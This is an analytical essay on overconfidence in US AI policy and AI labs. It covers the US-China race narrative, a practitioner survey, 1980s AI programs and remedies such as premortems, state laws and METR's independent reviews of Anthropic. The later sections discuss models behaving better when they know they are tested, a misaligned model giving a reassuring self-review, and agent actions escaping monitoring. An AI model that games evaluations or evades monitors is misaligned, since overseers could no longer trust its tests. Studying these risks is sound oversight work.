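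In July 2026 Anthropic called for tighter export controls, saying that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through unauthorized distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). On the podcast, Chhabra said that the American lead would probably be closer to 18 months without distillation, and he welcomed the administration's recent statements that distillation was a national security issue. One company's suspicion had become a government position, which another company could now cite to support the policy it wanted.

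By then the claim had some supporting evidence. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all published assessments of distillation on their platforms, although Baker pointed out that each company could see only its own platform. The assessments make it likely that distillation happens, but they don't show that it has shortened the United States' lead by nine months or a year. Baker thought Chinese labs would have very capable models even without distillation.

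The 18-month figure describes a hypothetical world, so nobody can check it by observation, and it came from a company asking for action against distillation. Anthropic's claim that rivals were closing the gap rapidly is also hard to reconcile with Chhabra's statement that the company's estimate of the gap had been "pretty consistent" as new Chinese models came out.

If Chhabra was right about distillation, an effective crackdown should widen the gap. Ahmed reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (November 2026) that chip controls and a crackdown on distillation might leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. That was still within the range Chhabra gave in the summer, so it is too early to say whether he was right.

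Officials also depend on companies to explain what the technology can do. At a July 2025 panel, recorded in the Aspen Security Forum's *Cracking the Code* (2025), Mulligan said that briefings followed no regular procedure and happened when people like her and Chhabra decided that the government needed to know something. After the 2024 election, the companies had to start again with "a whole new cast of characters". She also said that conversations once almost entirely about risk had turned toward opportunity, and that OpenAI had needed to think creatively about which demonstrations to show officials. Demonstrations chosen by a company are a poor guide to how often its product fails.

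At the same panel, Chhabra said he "wholeheartedly" supported the administration's pursuit of "AI dominance". Six days later, the White House published an AI Action Plan with the same goal. The administration already had this goal when he praised it, so he is very unlikely to have caused it. But when companies endorse an official goal and officials rely on those companies for information, neither group has much reason to ask whether the goal makes sense.

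### Where the race story came from

Companies have told officials that the United States is in an AI race with China since at least 2017. That year, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restrictions on American companies would help Chinese ones. Alexandr Wang's company, Scale AI, had won a $249 million Defense Department deal before Donald Trump's 2025 inauguration. The day after attending the inauguration, Wang ran a newspaper advertisement telling the president that America must win "the AI War".

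Businesses have used the race with China to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic says the United States must deny China advanced chips to stay ahead. Nvidia, which sells the chips, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Opponents of a California safety bill warned in 2024 that it would let China take the lead. If each company cites the race to support the policy that suits it, the race is probably not why it chose that policy.

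Academics also have interests. After DeepSeek's release, Stoyanovich, a computer scientist, testified to a House committee that DeepSeek had challenged the assumption that the United States would remain the leader in AI. She called for bold investment and support for academic research.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI policy, argues that the story of China racing to build superintelligence and dominate the world is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote him and agree that it is far from clear that such a race is under way. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race. The United States has allowed Nvidia to sell some powerful chips to China, which would be odd if the two countries were in a race for survival. But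 they warn that China may feel compelled to race if the story becomes widely believed.

Chinese policy documents give this argument some support. According to Transformer, the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence and focuses on using AI across the economy. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. A serious state effort to build AGI would require gathering the country's computing power in one place, which the government has not done.

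These critics are not independent of each other either. Much of the Transformer article is based on a paper that its writer co-wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and Transformer's editor, and Rendall and colleagues cite that paper too. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, has close links to Anthropic. The article discloses this and criticizes think tanks that Coefficient Giving also funded, so the shared funding doesn't seem to have softened its criticism of them.

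A claim can be true even if a company profits from it. China announced in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. A secret state program would not appear in a published plan. The critics have a good case that Washington has overstated the Chinese government's aims, but their case against the view that Chinese companies are strong competitors is much weaker, because those companies' models support that view.

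### Why six months might matter

Chhabra argues that even a short lead matters. If American models are the best at finding and exploiting security flaws, a government with six to nine months of exclusive access can repair its own systems first. He also thinks China might be ahead by now if the United States had not restricted its access to chips, because China has plenty of talent and energy but too little computing power.

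Other people expect a short lead to become permanent. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls this the dominance doctrine. Its supporters think that once AI can do most AI research, the leader will pull away and gain overwhelming military power. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that "a lead of mere months could be decisive". Anthropic predicted in a pitch to investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up.

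The value of a lead depends on how much AI speeds up research. If progress becomes twice as fast once models reach a certain level, a lab that gets there six months before its rival will have made a year's progress, at the old pace, by the time the rival arrives. If progress becomes ten times as fast, the lab will have made five years' progress. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed by late 2026, and AI was not the only cause. That makes a six-month lead more valuable than it used to be, but is far from enough to show that nobody could catch up. Meta caught up with the frontier in October 2026 after trailing for much of the previous year, though Anthropic's prediction was mainly about later years.

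People who hold the dominance doctrine need not be overconfident about winning. Amadori and colleagues note that these people take China seriously as a contender and generally do not predict with confidence that the United States and its allies will prevail. They think the United States must try to win because losing would be so bad, and someone can believe that while putting the chance of success at 40%.

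A country can also be ahead in one AI competition and behind in another. In *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, Klaassen and McDonald (2026) argue that the race that matters is to use AI throughout the economy, and that China may be years ahead in it. China has more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined, and in one survey 72% of people there said they trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States. The essay belongs to a series meant to challenge groupthink in American foreign policy. Yet Mulligan and Chhabra, who represented labs, had made much the same point to officials at Aspen six months earlier, when Chhabra warned that the United States could have the best models and still lose by adopting them too slowly.

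### What national-security practitioners think

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, September 2026) suggests that many people who work on national security are more cautious than their government. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, surveyed 111 practitioners and experts for it between April 30 and July 15. Of these, 87% were serving or had served in the US government, with a median of ten years' experience.

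The median respondent gave a 33% chance that AI would be operating outside human control within ten years. Answers varied widely, with the middle half running from 15% to 75%, but about 87% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. One in four gave a double-digit chance that AI would cause a global catastrophe by 2050.

Respondents also gave the highest risk of catastrophe they would accept. Among those who answered both questions, 61% estimated the actual risk to be at or above their limit. That group includes people who gave the same figure for both, so the result doesn't establish the report's claim elsewhere that most of them thought the risk exceeded their limit.

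The foreword says that respondents' preferred balance between speed and safety was "already tilted toward caution" and that they would not prioritize building general-purpose, highly autonomous systems. The Defense Department's AI strategy, published in January 2026, says the opposite: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Respondents' written answers were more divided than the foreword implies. Some wanted to win the competition with China, while others wanted to spend more on arms control even if it meant less capable AI. One respondent thought that leaders had been too worried about risk to innovate.

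The sample probably leans toward caution. The institute invited 350 people through its professional networks and asked participants to suggest others. People worried about AI may have been more willing to spend 30 to 50 minutes on the questions. The survey also had support from the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. There is also little reason to treat 33% as a reliable forecast, since Friedman found that security officials' quick probability judgments are poor.

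Even so, the answers fit badly with groupthink. Janis expected members of a group to lose their doubts, but these respondents had serious doubts and shared them freely when speaking confidentially. If the government is moving faster than they would like, the people who set policy may disagree with them, or may see the same danger but fear losing to China more.

The survey could not single out the few people who make the decisions, so groupthink among them remains possible. Respondents may also have kept their doubts to themselves at work because each thought colleagues wanted to race. A later survey could test this by asking people what they believe and what they think their colleagues believe. If most favored caution but thought most others favored speed, they would be misreading each other's silence, as Kennedy's advisers did before the Bay of Pigs.

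The written answers give more support to the idea that companies shape what officials believe. Many respondents thought their community lacked the expertise to assess AI for itself. One warned that this could make policymakers "overly reliant on industry claims". But respondents also complained that officials underestimated how fast AI was advancing, so dependence on companies had apparently not made the whole community believe them.

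### What a rival believes

China's opinion of its own chances could affect the United States as much as America's opinion of China's chances. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) consider what would happen if superintelligence gave the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. A rival that expected to lose would have a reason to attack the leader's data centers before the work was finished. It might hold back if it believed it could still win. But that belief would be reasonable only if the race were close, and then the leader would have no spare time to make its system safe.

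If China's leaders wrongly thought they were nearly level in AI, they would have less reason to attack but more reason to race. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments can each conclude that they have a good chance of winning the same competition.

Chinese officials have often had reason to send good news upward, because their superiors judge them partly by economic results that the officials help to report. In *Juking the Stats?* (2016), the political scientist Jeremy Wallace compared provinces' reported economic growth with their growth in electricity use, which attracts less attention. The gap widened in years when the provincial leadership changed, as it would if officials were inflating the figures when their careers were at stake. In 2017 the governor of Liaoning province admitted that local governments there had falsified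 their revenue figures for several years.

The same incentives can affect technology projects. In 2017 a district government in Wuhan backed a new company, Hongxin, that promised to make advanced computer chips. Its planned investment was 128 billion yuan, close to $20 billion, and the authorities listed it as a major project. In 2020 the district reported that the company was short of money and that the project might stall. The local government took over the company, which dismissed its staff in 2021 without having produced a commercial chip.

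Hongxin shows that Chinese officials can back an implausible plan, but it is weak evidence that they conceal failure from their superiors. The founders may have fooled the officials, and the district government itself reported the shortage of money. Hongxin was also a local chip venture, not a national AI program. No public evidence shows that officials have exaggerated China's progress in AI to Xi Jinping, though outsiders cannot read the reports he receives. Progress in AI may also be harder to exaggerate, because Chinese labs publish many of their models for anyone to download and test.

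Chinese experts who speak in public do not sound overconfident. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, who then led development of Alibaba's Qwen models, estimated a 20% or lower chance that a Chinese company would overtake the leading American labs within three to five years. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that China's strategy of spreading AI through the economy suits a country with strong industry and plenty of specialized data. China has fewer advanced chips and less money to spend on ever-larger models. Chhabra says the heads of Chinese labs constantly complain about their lack of computing power.

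People in China's AI industry who speak modestly about its position also have an interest in doing so. A lab that says it lacks chips may get more help from the state, and modest public statements may make foreign governments less alarmed. These speakers are also only a handful of people, those who talk to foreigners or speak at conferences. Their statements are weak evidence against overconfidence in the industry and almost no evidence of what China's leaders believe.

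### Two programs from the 1980s

Governments have raced to build intelligent machines before. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build computers that could reason and understand ordinary language. An early plan included a machine that would translate between languages with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and 90% accuracy.

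Japan's project alarmed Americans. In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned that Japan could take the lead in computing and called for a national response. Feigenbaum was an expert on the subject and had helped found companies that sold AI software. The same year, the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, proposed the Strategic Computing Initiative and cited Japan's project as part of its case to Congress. DARPA had its own reasons for wanting the program, but competition from Japan made it easier to fund.

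| | Fifth Generation | Strategic Computing |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 1982–1992 | 1983–1993 |
| Public money | About $400 million | About $1 billion |
| Promise | Computers that reason and converse | Machine intelligence, with a self-driving vehicle, a pilot's assistant and a system for managing naval battles |
| Result | Fast experimental machines, but few practical uses | Advances in computing, but no machine intelligence |

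Japan's researchers built computers with hundreds of processors that could draw logical inferences very quickly. But ordinary computers improved so fast that few people needed the specialized ones, and the project largely failed to fulfill its broader promises about language. In 1992 the ministry offered the project's software free to anyone.

DARPA's self-driving vehicle followed a road at walking pace in 1985 and reached about 20 kilometers an hour two years later, but it had trouble with shadows and changing light. Alex Roland and Philip Shiman conclude in their history, *Strategic Computing* (2002), that the program produced technical successes but did not achieve machine intelligence. The agency's work on automated planning helped the military move troops and equipment to the Persian Gulf in 1990.

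The promoters of both programs were too optimistic about how fast AI would advance. Today's labs have a much better record of predicting progress, and more than a billion people already use their products, so the failures of the 1980s give little reason to expect another one. Those failures are more relevant to how governments judge each other. American advocates treated Japan's published ambitions as a forecast of what it would achieve, a mistake much like the one behind the missile gap. The United States stayed ahead in computing, but largely because of cheap microprocessors and commercial software, which neither program set out to produce.

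## Do protected dissent and outside review correct overconfidence?

Organizations that worry about overconfidence usually seek disagreement by assigning a member to object, protecting employees who object on their own, or inviting outsiders to examine their plans. Which method helps depends on why the group is too confident. Protection can bring out the doubts of an employee who is afraid to speak, but it does not help when everyone on the team shares the same mistaken belief.

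### Assigned critics and real ones

A devil's advocate is assigned to argue against a group's plan, whatever he privately thinks of it. Janis wanted one at every meeting. In a 1990 meta-analysis of laboratory experiments on business decisions, the management researcher Charles Schwenk found that people who received a devil's advocate's critique of a plan generally made better decisions than people who received only an expert's recommendation. The evidence was weaker for dialectical inquiry, in which someone presents a rival plan built on opposite assumptions.

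Schwenk's result shows that an assigned critic can be better than none. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) compared assigned critics with people who really disagreed. They tested three kinds of devil's advocate: one who the group knew believed the position he was defending, one who they knew did not, and one whose opinion they did not know. Groups with a real dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups with any of the three. Asking someone to object therefore seems to weaken the objection, even when the group knows he believes it. In an earlier experiment, a devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for their original view.

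One possible reason is that a sincere objection is evidence in itself. Suppose a team is 80% confident that its plan is sound. A devil's advocate objects to every plan, so the team can learn only from his arguments. But if a colleague objects to 60% of bad plans and 20% of good ones, her objection is three times as likely when the plan is bad. The team's confidence should therefore fall to 57% before she explains her reasons.

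A group can also weaken a real dissenter by treating him as a devil's advocate. James Thomson, who worked on Asia policy under Kennedy and Johnson, described this in *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968). When Under Secretary of State George Ball began to express doubts about the Vietnam War, his colleagues encouraged him to become the in-house devil's advocate. They could then feel they had heard the other side, and the war continued to escalate.

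Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey compared real disagreement with the use of a devil's advocate among 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups all three members preferred the same option beforehand, and in others one member disagreed. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than the devil's advocate to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported their favorite option. This result is more relevant to a company than one from an experiment on students, but a better search for information doesn't guarantee a better decision. Stasser and Titus had found that disagreement helped little when nobody favored the best candidate.

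In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explains why she thinks playing devil's advocate doesn't work. Schwenk's results suggest that she goes too far, and that a team with no dissenters may still gain from appointing a devil's advocate. But a lab that has real dissenters would do better to use them. It could ask everyone to write down their view before a release meeting, and make sure someone who opposes the release attends.

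### Protecting people who object

Since 1971, US diplomats have been able to send objections to the State Department's leaders through its Dissent Channel, whose rules require a reply and forbid retaliation. The Wall Street Journal reported that 23 members of the embassy staff in Kabul used it in July 2021 to warn that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops left. The government fell on August 15, before the withdrawal was complete.

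The Kabul warning reached the top of the department and was, if anything, too optimistic about the timing, but the evacuation was still chaotic. Most messages sent through the channel stay confidential, so outsiders can't tell how many were as accurate as this one or how often they changed a decision.

Barkett and colleagues want AI labs to write down safety objections, answer them in writing, and send them upward without going through managers who have a deadline to meet. A rule like that would have taken Thiokol's objections to the officials above Mulloy and Reinartz on the night before the Challenger launch. It would have helped less in the previous four years, when most of the engineers agreed that the damaged O-rings were acceptable.

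### Imagining that the plan has failed

The psychologist Gary Klein popularized another technique, the premortem, in Harvard Business Review in 2007. Before a project begins, its leader asks the team to imagine that the project has failed badly. Each member spends a few minutes writing down possible reasons for the failure, and then the members take turns reading their reasons aloud. The leader uses the list to improve the plan.

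A premortem makes it easier to raise doubts because everyone's task is to find faults. It can also bring out facts that only one person knows. If Kennedy's advisers had held one in April 1961, someone who had looked at a map might have written that the mountains were eighty miles from the beach.

The evidence for premortems is weaker than their popularity suggests. Klein wrote that imagining an event had already happened made people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes, citing a 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington. But that study mainly found that people give more reasons for an event when told it is certain than when told it is only possible. The events were imaginary, so nobody could check whether the reasons were correct.

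Veinott, Klein and Wiggins ran a more direct test in 2010, in which 178 people evaluated a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic. A premortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than an ordinary critique or a list of pros and cons did. Lowering confidence helps only people who were too confident. If a plan has a 70% chance of working, a 15-point drop makes a team that started at 90% more accurate and a team that started at 70% less accurate. Calibration training has a similar limitation, since it made Friedman's officials more cautious without making them better informed.

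People can also imagine failure and ignore it. In experiments published in 2000 by Newby-Clark and colleagues, people who described how a task might go badly still predicted they would finish it early. They considered the bad scenarios implausible. Barkett and colleagues recommend a premortem before an AI model is released, but cite no test of one at an AI lab. A lab that tried it could record the team's estimated chance of success before and after the premortem, and check over several projects which estimate was more accurate.

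### An outside panel that made things worse

In the 1976 Team B exercise, CIA director George H. W. Bush let three panels of outsiders examine secret evidence on the Soviet Union and write their own estimates. One studied Soviet air defenses, another studied missile accuracy, and the best known, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet aims.

Pipes's panel had good access and was free to disagree with the CIA. But according to its own report, the organizers had deliberately picked people who took a "more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the intelligence agencies did. Its conclusions predictably reflected that view. The panel thought the Soviets might have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but they had about 235. It found no evidence of a Soviet system for detecting submarines without sound, but suggested that one might be in use anyway. CIA analysts later reasoned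 the same way about weapons they believed Iraq was hiding.

Raymond Garthoff, a former intelligence analyst and diplomat, concluded in a history the CIA published in 2003 that virtually all of the panel's criticisms had been wrong, and that its corrections always made the threat look larger. Pipes defended the panel for taking Soviet military doctrine seriously and for challenging the assumption that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. That challenge was reasonable, but it didn't require a panel whose members all leaned the same way.

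Choosing reviewers for their opinions works only if the organization already knows which way it is wrong. The CIA had underestimated Soviet missiles in the 1960s, so its critics assumed it was still too optimistic, and nobody set up a panel of people who thought it was too pessimistic. A lab could bias a review in either direction, by hiring reviewers who admire it or by hiring only people who expect AI to kill everyone. A verdict that anyone could have predicted from the list of reviewers is weak evidence. A lab would learn more from people chosen for their skill and record of accurate forecasts, including some who admire the lab and some who expect catastrophe.

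### What independence requires

Outside reviewers need the same information as insiders. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's in October 2026, to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed agreements in November with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the access of an employee.

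Reviewers also need to be able to criticize a lab without losing money or friends. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially, and it did not pay METR for the November assessment. Personal ties are harder to rule out. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies and that it works in a building that also hosts lab employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people he was auditing would normally have to step aside. METR has still contradicted Anthropic on important points, though it might have been harsher without these ties.

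The public needs to be able to read the results of outside review. METR staff at Anthropic can publish their conclusions without a company veto, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). But Anthropic can still require them to remove some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic had METR remove most of the key evidence from the November assessment, on the grounds that this evidence could speed up other AI developers.

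Finally, somebody has to be able to act on what reviewers find. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges objects that bank supervisors represent a government, whereas METR has no power over Anthropic that the company can't take back. But authority isn't enough without independence. The Federal Aviation Administration could have refused to certify the Boeing 737 MAX, but its managers overruled their own engineers' concerns.

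Barkett and colleagues want AI to have a body like the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes independently of the airlines and the FAA and publishes its findings in full. The board can't order anyone to follow its recommendations, so it depends on publicity and on regulators who can. METR also has to rely on persuasion. When it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated research, it had no power to make Anthropic improve its argument. Anthropic did plan some changes, and METR published a second version of its review to cover them. Even in that version, METR wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

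### Agreeing for different reasons

METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's claims about misalignment is a good test of what outside review can do. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, concluded that the risk of catastrophe was low. It argued that the company's models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behavior was very unlikely to have escaped notice, and that the company's safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm from milder misalignment.

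Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less trust in its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one.

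METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk in July was low, but for a different reason. Two people can likewise agree that a puppy is harmless, one because it is well trained and the other because it is small, and they will disagree once it grows up. If METR is right, the low risk in July is weak evidence about the risk from Anthropic's next models, even if the company repeats every test and gets the same results. A reader who noticed only that the reviewers agreed with Anthropic would miss this.

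In March, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement was that a model may behave better than usual when it knows it is being tested, which would make alignment tests less informative. Anthropic's August report also acknowledges this problem, listing as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. The report includes a review of the risk assessment by Claude. Claude may find real mistakes in the argument, but it can't give independent assurance about itself, because a misaligned model might also write a reassuring review.

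Jurkovic and colleagues described their October review as relatively lightweight. They conducted it under an arrangement that predated the employee-like access and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could find gaps in the argument but could not look for evidence that Anthropic had left out. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it, but removed nothing.

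### What withheld evidence does

Some examples in the internal report were missing from the public one, and these examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Earlier reviews also involved material that the public did not see. For the sabotage report, METR (2026) saw five passages that were left out of the public version, and used four criteria to judge whether leaving them out was justified.

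A company can mislead readers in this way without meaning to. Suppose its monitoring system faced 20 dangerous actions by AI agents, caught 12 and missed 8. The company withholds six misses because they would show attackers how to avoid detection, and one catch for the same reason. Each decision is reasonable on its own, but readers see 11 catches and 2 misses, a success rate of 85%, when the true rate is 60%.

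A reviewer who has seen all 20 cases can correct this without revealing secrets, by saying that the withheld cases are worse than the published ones. METR did roughly that in October. The correction works only for readers who trust the reviewer, since they can't check it. These readers are in a similar position to the officials who deferred to Dick Cheney because he had seen more secrets. It helps if a second reviewer, chosen by someone else, can see the same material.

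### Three state laws

Three American states have passed laws that make some of these remedies compulsory for the largest AI developers.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. It protects employees who assess or manage safety risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities or to a manager. The developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns, update them each month on what has happened to their reports, and inform the company's directors every quarter.

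New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers, it requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. It allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, about a millionth of what Anthropic is worth. The act mainly governs what companies disclose, while New York's general labor law protects employees who report a substantial danger to the public. Illinois's SB 315, a similar law that also takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first to require annual independent audits, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

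California's whistleblower rules could help where employees keep quiet out of fear. The monthly and quarterly updates could also help warnings get past middle managers, which the warnings at Thiokol did not. The rules can't help if employees have no doubts to report. The law also forbids developers from making misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, which will often include sincerely overconfident ones.

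Incident reports could slow the normalization of deviance, because the state, not the lab, decides what counts as an incident. A lab can't waive a state law the way Mulloy could waive NASA's launch constraint. But California's definition mostly covers events in which someone is hurt or the risk of catastrophe clearly increases. Under a standard like that, NASA would not have had to report an O-ring that came back damaged from a safe flight. The broader Aviation Safety Reporting System collects confidential reports of small mistakes and near misses from pilots and air traffic controllers. Barkett and colleagues want a similar system for AI.

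Audits have the best chance of correcting an error that everyone at a lab shares, but only if the auditors ask whether the evidence justifies the lab's conclusions, as METR did. If they only check that the lab followed its own framework, they could approve a lab whose standards are drifting. NASA's standards drifted before the Challenger disaster, for example, even though it mostly followed its procedures.

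These requirements may not last. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. The bill would override significant parts of state law while adding some federal safety rules. State laws also can't control a federal agency that builds its own AI. Such a program would need other reviewers, such as an inspector general or a congressional committee, and their findings might stay secret for decades, as the CIA inspector general's report on the Bay of Pigs did.

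### Who is left to review the labs

Outside review also needs people who understand frontier AI and don't work for the labs. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (2026), Frazier and the economist Bharat Chandar describe friends and colleagues leaving Stanford, the University of Texas and other universities for AI companies, and warn that society could lose the expertise it needs to govern what the labs build. Those who join also get to use models months ahead of the public ones. At OpenAI, the median researcher's AI agents do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for each day of human labor.

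The number of reviewers needed is not enormous. METR's November assessment of Anthropic took about as much work as one person could do in 27.5 weeks. If auditors had to examine ten questions of that size at each of six labs every year, they would need

10 × 6 × 27.5 = 1,650 weeks of work,

which is roughly 35 people working full time. The difficulty is finding 35 people who have the right skills, no shares in a lab and no close friends there, and who will turn down what a lab would pay them. Barkett and colleagues think the shortage will get worse, because people learn to evaluate frontier systems mainly by building them.

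Access to unreleased models is one way for outside reviewers to keep up without joining a lab. But a reviewer who hopes to be hired by the company she is reviewing has a reason to be lenient. Financial auditing has had the same problem, and American law makes members of an audit team wait a year before they can take a senior financial job at a company they have audited. A similar rule for AI would protect against this temptation, but it might discourage people from becoming reviewers.

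### What each remedy can reach

The best evidence for any of these remedies comes from small experiments on dissent. The judgments about laws and outside review are based on a few cases.

| Remedy | Doubts that people keep quiet about | Errors that everyone shares |
|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocate | Little help | Some help, if his arguments are good |
| Including people who already disagree | Helps if they feel safe | Helps if they have different information or assumptions |
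| Premortem | Should help | Only for causes that someone can imagine |
| Whistleblower protection | Helps when people are afraid | No help |
| Incident reports | Some help | Helps if small warnings count |
| Independent review with full access | Helps if staff can talk to reviewers in confidence | Best chance, if reviewers don't share the error |
| Calibration training | No help | Makes people less sure of the error but doesn't correct it |

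None of these measures does much about a lab that knows the risk and accepts it because it expects its rivals to continue. More accurate beliefs might even give the lab more reason to race, if its rivals turned out to be close behind.

Protected dissent and outside review also do little to correct a lab's belief that it is ahead of its rivals or safer than they are. A reviewer with complete access to Anthropic can learn how good Anthropic's models and safeguards are, but not how good OpenAI's are. METR now has agreements with both companies, so it may come to know better than either of them how they compare. It would probably need permission from both to tell them.
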